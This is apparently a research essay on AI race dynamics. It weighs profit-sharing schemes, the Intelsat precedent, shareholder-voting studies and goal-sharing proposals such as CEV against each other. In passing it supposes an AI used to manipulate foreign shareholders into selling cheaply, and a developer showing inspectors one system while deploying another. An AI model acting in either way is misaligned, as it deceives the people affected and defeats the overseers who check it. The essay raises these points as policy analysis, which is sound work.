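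Other countries may copy the American approach. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* notes similar calls from lawmakers in South Korea, where the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix are earning huge profits. If each country with a successful AI industry paid only its own citizens, people in other countries would receive nothing, and each government with a fund would have another reason to want its own companies to win.

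Norway avoids part of this problem because its fund invests only abroad. A diversified American fund could hold shares in Chinese developers, and a Chinese fund could hold shares in American ones. Each government would then gain something when the other country's developers succeeded. Both governments would first have to relax their investment restrictions and trust each other not to seize the shares.

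In its paper, OpenAI acknowledges that "the solutions—must ultimately be global", as quoted by The Decoder, but the wealth fund it proposes is for the citizens of one country. Musk's gift is also national. With SpaceX shares at about $150, the gift would cost around $11 billion and give each American child more than ten times as much as a $70 billion worldwide fund could give each person.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund comes closer to a plan that could pay people abroad. It could donate to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and the reported terms do not limit it to Americans. The board could add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the initial 5% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price Promise* (2026). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the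 rises compounded, the fund could own 11% of Anthropic by the time the company was worth $5.1 trillion, a stake of about $560 billion, or $68 for each person on Earth.

The board does not have to make those additions, and Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline. The fund will also be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, rather than a charity. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace in *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Americans would have a firmer claim on a fund that Congress created than anyone would have on this one.

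A worldwide fund that owned 5% of the six large companies would do little to reduce racing, even if it were reliable. If the fund divided its benefits by population, a country with a sixth of the world's people would have an interest worth about $133 billion and, at a 5% payout, would receive under $7 billion a year. That interest would amount to about 0.8% of each company, less than the 1% stake that barely changed safety in the race model.

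A larger worldwide fund would have more effect, but American politicians would find it hard to defend. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if everyone received an equal share, roughly 96 cents of every dollar would go abroad. A company can choose to share money this way without asking voters, if its shareholders agree. Congress would have to explain to people worried about their jobs why most of the money from American AI companies should go to other countries, including China.

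## Past evidence on whether shared ownership softens rivalry

No rival state has bought a large share of a leading AI developer, so estimates of how one would react come from models. But countries have jointly owned an important technology before, voters have held shares whose value depended on peace with an enemy, and investors often own several competing companies. None of these cases is very close to an AI race, but they involve real owners who had something to gain or lose.

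### Intelsat, a satellite network with shareholders

Intelsat was a consortium of countries that built and ran the first global communications satellite network. Forethought modelled its international AGI project on Intelsat, and Bostrom lists an "Intelsat for AI" among the alternatives to his own plan.

Intelsat began in 1964 with eleven countries, according to COMSAT (1978), the private company that Congress set up to invest for the United States. The GAO, the American government's audit office, explains that other countries also named an investor, usually a telecommunications body.

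The first shares were based on each country's expected use of the satellites. COMSAT took 61%, western European investors took 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia took 8.5% between them. Later members could take up to 17% in total, which would shrink every existing share in proportion, so COMSAT's share could not fall below 50.6%. Each member's votes were proportional to its share. A major decision needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so COMSAT could block any decision but at first needed some European support to pass a major one. COMSAT also managed the network.

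The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, Intelsat recalculated the shares every year based on each member's use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the mid-1990s. By 1983, Intelsat had 109 members and had taken over management from COMSAT.

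This is probably the best precedent for a leading state peacefully giving up majority ownership of a technology it dominated. But the United States had unusually good reasons to share. A satellite link to Brazil is useless unless Brazil has a ground station, so each new member made the network more valuable to the existing ones. American firms also won most of the contracts to build the satellites. The Pentagon did not rely on Intelsat for its most sensitive messages, because it had begun launching its own communications satellites in 1966. By contrast, an AI developer does not need its rival to have AI, and nobody has found a way to keep the military uses of AI in a separate system.

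Forethought copies the idea of a temporary first agreement. Its draft treaty calls for a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The other members had bargaining power in the Intelsat negotiations because the United States still needed their traffic and ground stations, but it might not need anything from other members five years after building AGI.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

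Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union, could join Intelsat. But the Soviet Union made few international calls, so it would have had very few votes in an organisation that an American company ran.

The United States also had competitive motives. In 1997 Gleason, an American telecommunications official, testified that Intelsat was meant partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union's dominance in space technology. Sharing ownership with allies was one way to compete with the Soviet Union, which was outside Intelsat.

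In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies founded their own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, which gave every member one vote. This was much fairer than Intelsat in theory, but as a declassified CIA memorandum points out, only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites, so it would decide all the major policies anyway. A country with shares in an AI project could be in the same position if another country had all the computers.

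The Soviet Union began cooperating with Intelsat in 1985. Observers expected it to join, but *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat*, which draws on a 1989 report for Congress, notes that it still had not. It joined in 1991, the year it dissolved. The Cold War was already ending by then, so joint ownership can hardly have ended it.

### What members built anyway

France and West Germany owned parts of Intelsat from the start and still developed their own communications satellite, Symphonie. They had no rocket that could launch it. In 1965 the White House had told American agencies to withhold help that would encourage competing satellite systems, and the United States launched Symphonie in 1974 on condition that its owners not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments that they needed their own rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. American limits on chip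 exports could similarly encourage Chinese chipmakers to develop alternatives, even if Chinese investors owned shares in American AI companies.

The permanent agreement required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system and to avoid causing Intelsat significant economic harm. European and Arab countries went through this process and built regional systems. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and launched its own communications satellite in 1984.

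The most serious commercial challenge came from the largest shareholder, the United States. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing international satellite systems were in the national interest, and the American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite four years later.

Still, for about twenty years Intelsat's members had no competing worldwide commercial network. Shared ownership may partly explain this, since it gave each member a working service and a return on its investment. But until Europe developed the Ariane rocket, they also had almost no way to launch a competitor without American permission. They began building their own systems about as soon as they could, which suggests that the lack of other rockets held them back more than shared ownership did.

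### An experiment with Israeli voters

Unlike the Intelsat case, an experiment can show what people would have done without shares, because it compares people who received shares with similar people who did not.

Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, studied 1,345 Jewish Israelis before the March 2015 general election. They randomly chose 1,036 to receive an investment initially worth about $50 or $100 and used the other 309 for comparison. Some people got Israeli shares or an Israeli index fund, some got Palestinian ones, and some got a voucher they could spend on an index fund.

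Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings. Anyone who failed to enter a decision lost that tenth, which gave them a reason to keep paying attention. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys that looked unrelated. When participants were later asked what the study was about, only one mentioned the election.

In Israel, left-wing and right-wing parties differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart peace talks, and the right was sceptical of them.

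| Vote in 2015 | Not offered investments | Offered investments |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |
| Centre and other | 39.4% | 37.9% |

The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013. After adjusting for that vote, income, religion and other differences, Jha and Shayo estimated that the left gained about 6 points and the right lost 4.4. The second estimate is less certain, because a difference that large would occur by chance alone about one time in 15. They had deliberately recruited extra swing voters, and when the sample is reweighted to match the electorate, the left's gain is 4.3 points and the right's loss is 5.1.

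These are large effects for $50. The evidence suggests that shareholders weren't voting to protect their shares. The researchers made a third of the investors cash out just before the election, and those people shifted at least as much as those who still held shares. Doubling the portfolio from $50 to $100 also increased the effect only slightly.

Instead, the participants seem to have changed their minds about what was good for the country. They became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Cautious people changed the most, probably because following the market had made them more aware of the risks of leaving the conflict as it was.

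On average, the investors did not become more optimistic about what peace would do for Israel's security, but they gave more weight to the economy. This suggests that shares may not calm a government that fears a hostile army with better AI.

In April 2016, the researchers reached 943 of the original participants. Those who had been offered investments were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left. They were also slightly more willing to make concessions, though that difference could be due to chance.

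### Owning the other side's shares

Jha and Shayo particularly wanted to know whether Israelis who owned Palestinian shares would change more than those who owned Israeli ones, but overall they did not. Support for concessions rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, and the shift in votes was, if anything, smaller among people with Palestinian shares.

Two effects may have offset each other. People with Palestinian shares were 40 percentage points more likely to say that peaceful relations were the main influence on the shares' value. But people were less likely to accept these shares and spent less time on them. The Israeli shares also happened to do better during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

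If the result holds elsewhere, a Chinese saver might learn as much about the cost of a conflict from a fund of Chinese companies as from shares in Anthropic. That would be convenient, because neither government would have to let the other's citizens invest in its companies. It would also remove one reason for selling American AI shares to Chinese savers.

The bigger problem is that these participants owned shares in companies that suffer from conflict. When polls before the election predicted a one-point gain for the right, the Israeli shares in the experiment fell by about 1.6%. Jha and Shayo expected large stakes in companies that profit from conflict to have a weaker effect, and had avoided companies with obvious ties to defence. Many AI companies may similarly profit from rivalry. Someone who owns Nvidia shares could notice each week that the price rises when governments and laboratories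 spend more on racing, and draw the opposite lesson to the one the Israeli participants drew.

The participants were also ordinary voters, unlike most of the people who decide whether to race. Owning shares did not change how people voted in the West Bank or the Jerusalem region, where many had the most to lose from a territorial compromise or held strong religious views. Defence officials and company founders may be just as hard to sway. A five-point shift among voters can still change who those officials are in a democracy, but China's leaders do not face elections of that kind.

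*Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*, a related paper by the same researchers, reports that Israelis who held or traded shares for up to seven weeks became about 6 percentage points more likely to say that most people can be trusted, an increase of about a quarter. Such trust could make it easier for rivals to reach a bargain, but trusting most people is very different from trusting a foreign government with AGI.

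Investors who lose money can react differently. *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship*, by Hilt and Rahn, studied the Liberty Bonds that Americans bought during the First World War. The bonds lost value while a Democrat was president, and counties where more people owned them turned against the Democrats in 1920 and 1924. Hilt and Rahn separated the effect of the bonds from other differences between counties by using the 1918 influenza epidemic, which had disrupted the largest sales campaign more in some places than in others. If AI shares collapsed after an American safety order, foreign owners might likewise blame Washington and become more hostile than if they had never invested.

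### Shareholders who went to war

A study of seventeenth-century England looks more directly at people in power. Overseas trading companies had begun selling shares, so landowners who knew nothing about shipping could invest in voyages to Asia and the Americas. Saumitra Jha told Kinni (2015), in *Saumitra Jha*, that about 23% of the members of Parliament who served between 1575 and 1630 made such investments.

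The king controlled war, foreign policy and customs duties, which largely determined whether the voyages made money. He was also taking more of the proceeds. Customs from overseas trade grew from about 5% of the Crown's income in 1552 to more than half in 1642, when Parliament and the king went to war.

Jha (2015), in *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, compared 528 members of the Parliament that fought the war. Those who owned overseas shares were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely to side against the king than otherwise similar members, and 21 to 25 points more likely to lend money for the defence of London against him. Shares in domestic companies had no clear effect, which fits the explanation, because the king had much less power over property at home.

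People who buy risky shares may simply be readier to rebel. To deal with this, Jha (2008), in *Shares, Coalition Formation and Political Development*, used Francis Drake's return in 1580 from his voyage around the world, which set off a national craze for overseas ventures. Men who came of age around then were more likely to invest than men who came of age later, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. The investors in this group were about 60% more likely to support reform. The estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the method, since later figures differ from this one, but the direction has stayed the same.

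So shares did give people with different interests a common cause, and the study is among the better evidence that owning shares can influence powerful politicians. But the common cause was a war that killed more than 200,000 people. The king's attempt to arrest five members of Parliament was a major step towards that war, and Jha estimates that four of the five would have been royalists if they had not owned shares.

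The winners then used the state to protect their investments. Parliament greatly expanded the navy, and in 1652 England began a war with the Dutch, its main commercial competitor in Asia. English investors had become more united and more aggressive towards foreigners. If Americans own most AI shares, these shareholders may want Washington to treat Chinese developers the same way.

Like those members of Parliament, foreign shareholders in an American AI company would depend on a government they did not control. If that government raised taxes or restricted sales abroad, owning the shares would give them a grievance.

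Jha also gave Kinni a more peaceful example. In the 1870s the Japanese government replaced the samurai's feudal income with bonds, and some of the samurai most likely to resist modernisation became bankers. The exchange was unusually close to paying the losing side to stop competing. Samurai in Satsuma still rebelled in 1877, a year after the government made the exchange compulsory. The government won because it already had a modern army. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable advantage over the other.

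### Companies with the same owners

Economists have written extensively about common ownership, in which the same investors own parts of competing firms. Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and a fare cut by the first would raise its profit by $10 million and reduce the second's by $12 million. An investor who owns 5% of only the first airline would gain $500,000 from the cut, but one who owns 5% of both would lose $100,000 and would prefer that the first airline keep its fares unchanged.

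Managers who faithfully served investors with shares in competing companies would give some weight to their competitors' profits. In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) calculated this weight for the large companies in the S&P 500 index. It rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017, when such a manager would have valued a dollar of a competitor's profit at about 70 cents.

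In the earlier race-model example, half of an enmity of 0.8 came from lost income. A weight of 0.7 on a competitor's income would reduce the enmity to 0.52 and raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to about 0.38, a much bigger improvement than a 20% stake would bring. It is unclear whether managers really give competitors' income that much weight.

The best-known evidence that shared ownership softens rivalry is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), in which Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied American air fares from 2001 to 2014. They took the usual measure of market concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, and added a term for shared owners. The added term was about ten times the increase in concentration that would normally make officials suspicious of a merger. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate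 owners.

Airlines choose routes and investors choose shares for many reasons, so the researchers also looked at an event outside the industry. In 2009 the fund manager BlackRock agreed to buy a large competitor, Barclays Global Investors, which gave some airlines more owners in common. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal increased shared ownership most.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) challenge this result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They point out that the measure combines ownership with each airline's market share. If an airline becomes more popular on a route, its fares and its share can both change, whoever owns it. They found that the link with fares came from the market shares and disappeared when they isolated the ownership part. Several large airlines also went bankrupt in those years, and the results depend on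 how much control one assumes their shareholders kept. Azar and colleagues have defended their findings, and the dispute continues.

Evidence from another industry favours the sceptics. In a separate paper on breakfast cereal, Backus and colleagues found that prices looked more like those of firms that act only in their own interest than those of firms that consider their common owners' interests.

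It is also unclear how a fund that owns 6% of an airline would get it to charge more for a flight from Denver to Dallas. Most plausibly, the fund takes no action and the effect comes through executive pay. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón et al., 2023) found that companies with more common owners tie their executives' pay less closely to performance, which gives the executives less reason to compete hard. At an AI company, weaker pay incentives would do little to restrain founders who already own billions of dollars of its shares.

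### Common owners and research

Research matters more to an AI race than prices do, and common ownership can either increase or reduce it. Someone who owns shares in two firms will want less research if one firm's discovery mainly takes customers from the other, but more if the other firm can copy the discovery, because then both benefit. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, showed mathematically that shared ownership reduces research when little knowledge leaks between firms and increases it when a lot does.

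In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, Antón and colleagues found that common ownership is associated with more innovation among firms that use similar technology and less among firms that sell similar products. The leading AI laboratories fit both descriptions because they copy each other's methods within months and compete for the same customers, so nobody can say in advance whether common owners would slow them down.

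Safety research is a more hopeful case. If one laboratory finds a better way to control its systems, the others can use it, and everyone benefits from a lower risk of disaster. An investor who owns shares in several laboratories has more reason to pay for such work than one who owns shares in only one. But the same investor might equally welcome a discovery that makes every laboratory's systems more powerful.

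The closest parallel to an AI race may be the development of new drugs. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied venture capital funds that owned parts of several drug start-ups. When one start-up pulled ahead, the funds tended to hold back a competing project at another, withhold money from it or redirect it. The funds stopped part of the race because they had enough influence over the lagging start-up and did not mind which company won.

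Investors would find it harder to stop an AI laboratory in third place, because its founders often control the votes and it can look for money elsewhere. Investors who own stakes in several leading AI laboratories also seem so far to have financed them all. No investor could tell the American or Chinese government to stop racing.

A drug company that loses a race loses only money, whereas AI competitors would still fear each other's control even if they valued each other's profits as much as their own. In that case, the leader's safety in the race-model example would reach only 0.5.

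## Sharing money compared with sharing the AI's goals

A share of the profits can weaken a rival's motive to race only if the rival wants something money can buy. The share it needs then depends on how much money would satisfy its wants and how much it trusts the winner to pay.

### Wants that run out

Some wants are satiable, meaning a limited amount of money can meet them. Bostrom uses galaxies to show how little of an astronomical windfall meeting them would take. A person with ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as a person with 1,000 galaxies. If the owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away one of them, or 0.1%, everyone alive could have ten solar systems, because a galaxy of 100 billion stars has ten for each of ten billion people.

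Bostrom doesn't think anyone should count on this. The galaxies might have other claimants, the universe might be a computer simulation, and generous people might become less generous after such an upheaval.

Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a government that cares mostly about consumers and slightly about farm animals to show how wealth makes generosity easier. While the country is poor, the government allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the country is rich enough that higher meat prices no longer hurt anyone much, the government discourages the practice. A government that cared nothing for animals would never discourage it. A winner of the AI race who cared slightly about its rivals could likewise be generous to them once it was rich, if the only objection was cost.

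Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied similar reasoning to conflict in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). Suppose two parties each own 50 of the world's 100 units of resources. If the total grows to 150 and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 15, down from 50. If the total grows to 100,000 and one party takes 90%, the other has 10,000, or 200 times what it started with.

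Drexler adds that trying to take most of the wealth is risky. He measures welfare by the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. By that measure, a party's welfare gain from taking 90% of the larger total is only about 8.5% bigger than its gain from taking half. The party should therefore settle for half if trying for 90% has more than about an 8% chance of starting a conflict that leaves it no richer than today.

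A later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that the logarithm is not quite right. The logarithm gives the same value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would want the first far more. This error understates the case for sharing, since real wants may run out sooner than the logarithm implies.

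The harder problem is that leaders have to believe in the growth before it happens. Drexler complained in 2018 that the technologies officials find credible did not overlap with those that physics allows. A government that expects its economy to grow by 3.5% a year will still think a rival's gain could come at its expense.

### How small a share could be

Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of winning a race for a prize worth 1,000 times its present wealth, and the loser gains nothing. If the rival's present wealth is 1 and its welfare is the natural logarithm of its wealth, its present welfare is ln 1, or 0.

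- Winning would leave it with 1,001, for a welfare of ln 1,001, or about 6.91.
- Racing is therefore worth 0.3 × 6.91, or about 2.07, on average.
- A certain share x of the prize is worth ln(1 + 1,000x). This equals 2.07 when 1 + 1,000x is about 7.9, so x is about 0.7%.

A rival with logarithmic utility that fully trusted the winner would do as well with 0.7% of the prize as with a 30% chance of all of it. One that valued every dollar equally would need 30%. The share needed also depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize were worth only half of the rival's present wealth, even a rival with logarithmic utility would need about 26%.

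If the rival thinks the winner will pay with probability q, and expects nothing otherwise, the promise is worth q × ln(1 + 1,000x), which again has to reach 2.07. If q is 50%, the logarithm has to be about 4.15, so 1 + 1,000x is about 63 and the share is about 6%. If q is 30%, the logarithm has to be 6.91, which requires promising the whole prize, so no share is enough when q is below 30%.

| Chance that the winner pays | Share needed if every dollar counts equally | Share needed with logarithmic wants | The same, if racing adds a 20% risk of disaster |
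|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 75% | 40% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 60% | 6% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 75% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 30% | the whole prize | the whole prize | 0.15% |
| 20% | no share is enough | no share is enough | 0.3% |

If a rival's desire for wealth has a limit, a promise it trusts can be very small, but the rival must still trust it just as much. Without a risk of disaster, a rival will stop only if it thinks payment is at least as likely as its own victory. This holds even if it wants nothing beyond ten times its present wealth. If such a rival had a 30% chance of winning, a promise with a 30% chance of payment would need to offer only 0.9% of the prize, but a less credible promise would fail at any size.

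A deal can be much easier to reach if the rival's own racing creates a risk of disaster. The last column assumes that racing adds a 20% chance of a disaster that would reduce the rival's welfare by as much as winning would raise it. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 2.07 − 0.2 × 6.91, or about 0.28. A promise of a quarter of the prize could match that even with only a 5% chance of being paid. If racing added more than about a 23% chance of disaster, the rival would be better off stopping even without payment.

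This advantage disappears if the leader would run the same risk anyway. The rival then faces a 20% chance of disaster whether it stops or not, so it again needs 0.7% of the prize if payment is certain, or 6% if it thinks payment is 50% likely. It would need more if it considered itself the safer developer. If it thought its own AI carried a 10% risk and the leader's carried 20%, it would need about 1.2% if payment were certain, and no share would be enough unless it thought payment was at least 37.5% likely.

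If wants are satiable, the earlier estimates of how much shareholdings help also look too low. In the race-model example, half of an enmity of 0.8 came from lost income, and a 20% stake in the leader removed only a fifth of that half. With logarithmic wants and a prize worth 1,000 times the rival's wealth, the same stake removes about 77% of that part, because ln 201 is about 77% of ln 1,001. The leader's safety then rises from 0.25 to 0.41 instead of 0.28. Even a 1% stake would raise it to 0.30. But the rival would have to expect a prize that large and trust the payments completely.

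The leader would also find it easy to make a deal. If it is as rich as the rival today and has the remaining 70% chance of winning, a guaranteed 12.5% of the prize would be as good for it as racing. Together, the two need about 13%, which leaves 87% to divide however they like.

### Wants that more wealth cannot satisfy

That surplus vanishes if each party cares about being richer than the other. Suppose they start out equally rich, and each measures its welfare by the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to the other's. The rival would now need about 6% of the prize if payment were certain, or 80% if it thought payment only 50% likely. At 6%, the leader is no better off than if it had raced. Neither side gains from a deal unless it also reduces the risk of disaster.

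Drexler thinks growth can make it easier to satisfy people who want more than others have, because the rich can stay richer than everyone else while everyone lives well. In his example, billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. A person who wants a bigger house than the neighbours might accept that. But *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that a desire for power over other people is harder to deal with.

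Security also depends partly on how strong a country is compared with its rivals. A government that accepted 0.7% of the prize would become about eight times as rich as it is now, while a leader that started out equally rich would become about 994 times as rich. The government would then face a rival with 125 times its wealth and probably far better weapons.

Drexler proposes building defences so effective that one country's resources no longer threaten another. This would help end arms races in which each side mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. He says such stability is achievable but does not explain in detail how. A defence ministry is unlikely to give up its own AI project for a defensive system that nobody has built.

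Sharing money helps least when a rival objects to what the winner will do with its AI. A government that expects the winner to spread a hateful ideology can spend its share on opposing it, but the winner could outspend it by more than a hundred to one. Donation enmity concerns who receives the money, so it doesn't cover objections to how the AI is used. Bostrom and colleagues' case for small amounts of generosity doesn't apply either, because the two sides disagree about much more than cost.

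### Why a rival may refuse a generous offer

Political scientists have studied a similar puzzle about war. Fighting destroys wealth, so two states should both do better by agreeing on roughly the division a war would produce, without fighting it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway.

Fearon argued that the lack of a world government does not fully explain why wars happen. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies his work to superintelligence, summarises his two main explanations: states hide and exaggerate their strength, and they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement.

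The first explanation applies to any deal over AI profits. A rival with a 30% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 0.7% of the prize, but it could demand about 3% if it persuaded the leader that its chance was 50%. The leader cannot check the claim without inspecting the rival's models and chips, which the rival has good reasons to hide.

A side payment is money that one party gives another to accept a deal. It can help when the parties want something they cannot divide, such as being first. Powell (2006) argued that even an indivisible prize need not cause a war, because the states could draw lots for it. But the loser might not accept the result, so he treats this as another commitment problem.

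A shift in power can ruin a deal that both sides want. In a simple example, two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, but the war would destroy 10% of the benefits. Fighting now is therefore worth 450 to each state, while an equal split is worth 500.

Suppose one of the two states will have a much better weapon after the first year, raising its chance of winning a war to 90%. It could then expect to gain 729 of the remaining 900 by fighting, so it would leave its rival at most 171. Even if the rival received all 100 in the first year, it would end up with at most 271. The rival does better by attacking now, although both would prefer the equal split. The state that expects the weapon may sincerely promise that split, but its rival can see that the other state will soon be able to take the money back.

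Peace would be possible if the weapon raised the stronger state's chance of winning to no more than about 68%. It also depends on how fast power shifts. *War as a Commitment Problem*, a summary of Powell's article, notes that Fearon found a peaceful outcome when power shifts steadily, whereas Powell is concerned with rapid shifts. If AI changes the balance of power a little each year, states can keep adjusting their bargain, but a sudden jump to superintelligence would leave them no time to do so.

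Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. When Czechoslovakia gave up its border region, it also lost the fortifications it needed to defend the rest of the country. A state that closed its AI laboratories in return for a share of someone else's profits would be in a similar position, because it would have given up its best means of making the winner pay.

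One remedy is for the leader to pay before power shifts, but it may not have enough money. In the worked example, a 0.7% share is worth about seven times the rival's present wealth, so a leader only as rich as the rival could not pay that in advance. It could hand over shares instead, but their value would still depend on the safeguards against expropriation. OpenAI's profit cap did not last even though no one threatened force.

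The winner might avoid sharing its gains without breaking its promise, by using its AI to persuade foreign shareholders to sell cheaply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the human party had a qualified AI adviser, but the losing side might not have one as capable as the winner's AI.

### Building the AI to serve everyone

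Developers could instead build the AI to serve their rivals as well as themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes one version of this. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share under those conditions.

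One of Yudkowsky's rules for the designers is "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic." The initial dynamic is the procedure the AI starts with. If it favours the programmers or their country, everyone else has a reason to stop them or to build a different AI first. Treating everyone alike removes much of that reason.

He argues for this by asking what advice an outsider could reasonably give the programmers. A man he calls Dennis thinks he should personally own the world. Other people want the programmers to ignore Dennis, but they cannot ask for the world themselves, because the programmers will delete any adviser's own name from the advice. This leaves a general rule that nobody can use to claim special treatment.

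He then imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who worry that their own mistakes could ruin the future of Islam. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, but he might agree to include the whole world and to ask what people would want if they were wiser. He would give the programmers the same advice. They can accept it because they expect wiser people to embrace Islam, while the American presumably expects something else.

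This is a clever way to get enemies to agree, but it works only if neither side knows the result. Yudkowsky admits that he would not want the terrorists to discover that everyone ends up an atheist, because they might be tempted to interfere. This makes verification a problem, because rivals will want to check what the AI would do before they trust it, and a thorough check could show one of them that it would lose.

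Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The other parties would then learn almost nothing they could fight over. But a judge from the eighteenth century might well have vetoed the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky expects any good future to include something that would horrify people today. China and the United States would also have to agree on a judge.

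Yudkowsky limits his claim to developers who would rather not give others a reason to fight. He sets aside anyone who wants to take over the world, and says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that this passage recommends ignoring the politics of AI design. The objection is serious for a race between states, because some of the competitors may be the people Yudkowsky sets aside.

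LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists other problems with the procedure: it would be very hard to program, and human values might not converge however wise people became. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his paper obsolete almost immediately, because he had mixed up the AI's starting procedure with a description of a pleasant future. These problems don't undermine his rule about not giving people a reason to fight, since it would apply to any procedure that treated rivals fairly.

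Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* offers a more modest model. People's values change over their lifetimes, and societies usually keep the peace through norms and laws instead of making everyone value the same things. An AI could similarly respect each country's right to govern itself, even if it had no view on how the country should be governed.

### What each kind of sharing can guarantee

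| | A share of the money | A place in the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties divide | income, which each can spend as it likes | influence over what the AI does |
| When outsiders can check it | now, for shares already transferred; later, for each payment as it falls due | not reliably yet; they can read the published goals and test the AI's behaviour |
| Whom the rival must trust | the winner and its government, for as long as it expects payment | whoever trains the AI and whoever can change it later |
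| What happens if values conflict | each side promotes its own values, and the richer side can do more | the AI has to favour one side, find a compromise or leave each side to govern itself |

Sharing money is easier to check than sharing the AI's goals, and this is probably the most important difference between them today. A foreign government can confirm that it owns 1% of a company and see whether last year's dividend arrived, but it cannot inspect an AI system and confirm that the system will respect its interests in ten years. Tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, and a developer could show inspectors one version of the system and use another.

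But including a rival's interests in the AI's goals could protect the rival where money would not. If a powerful AI really would refuse to help invade other countries, their governments would not have to trust each new president to leave them alone. A dividend cannot stop an invasion, and the invader could also cancel the dividend.

The people who control the AI could also change its goals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, points out that the first project to build AGI has to choose what its AI will serve. The obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board final say, including the power to amend the AI's written principles. If the AI improved quickly enough, that board could become something close to a world government. A rival would need to trust every future board, unless the developers made the goals very hard to change.

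Fixing the goals permanently would also be dangerous, because the designers might have made a mistake. Yudkowsky wants it to be possible to rewrite the starting procedure according to people's extrapolated wishes. That is sensible if the AI understands those wishes correctly, but a later revision could remove the guarantee that a nervous rival relies on today.

Deciding whom to include is harder for goals than for money. Forethought warns that after AGI, a country could increase its population very quickly with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If every new person counted equally, the fastest-growing country could take control. Forethought therefore prefers to fix each country's voting power in advance. Yudkowsky would start from the people alive when the AI begins, but the AI could later include others. Someone who owns 1% of a company doesn't face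 this problem as long as the company cannot freely issue new shares.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that gives every country a say. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than moving from there to eight billion. That may be right about preventing dictatorship, but the coalition would leave out the governments most likely to race. Forethought itself warns that excluded countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack the project.

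### The case for combining them

The race model gives a rough idea of what sharing money and guaranteeing the AI's goals could achieve together. In the earlier example, removing the half of the enmity that came from income raised the winner's safety only to 0.5. A perfect guarantee about the AI's goals would remove the other half, which came from fear of the rival's control, and would also raise safety to 0.5. If the money share and the guarantee each removed only three quarters of their own half, enmity would fall to 0.2 and the winner could choose full safety.

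Neither kind of sharing would have to work perfectly, but the rival would have to believe in both. If the rival thought the guarantee about the AI's goals had only a 50% chance of holding, enmity would fall to 0.35 and safety would reach about 0.57, which is still better than with perfect money sharing alone.

Forethought recommends giving countries outside its proposed coalition major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. This is a much smaller request than a say in all of the AI's goals. China and the United States could disagree about religion, free speech and the purpose of human life and still both want an AI that refuses to overthrow their governments.

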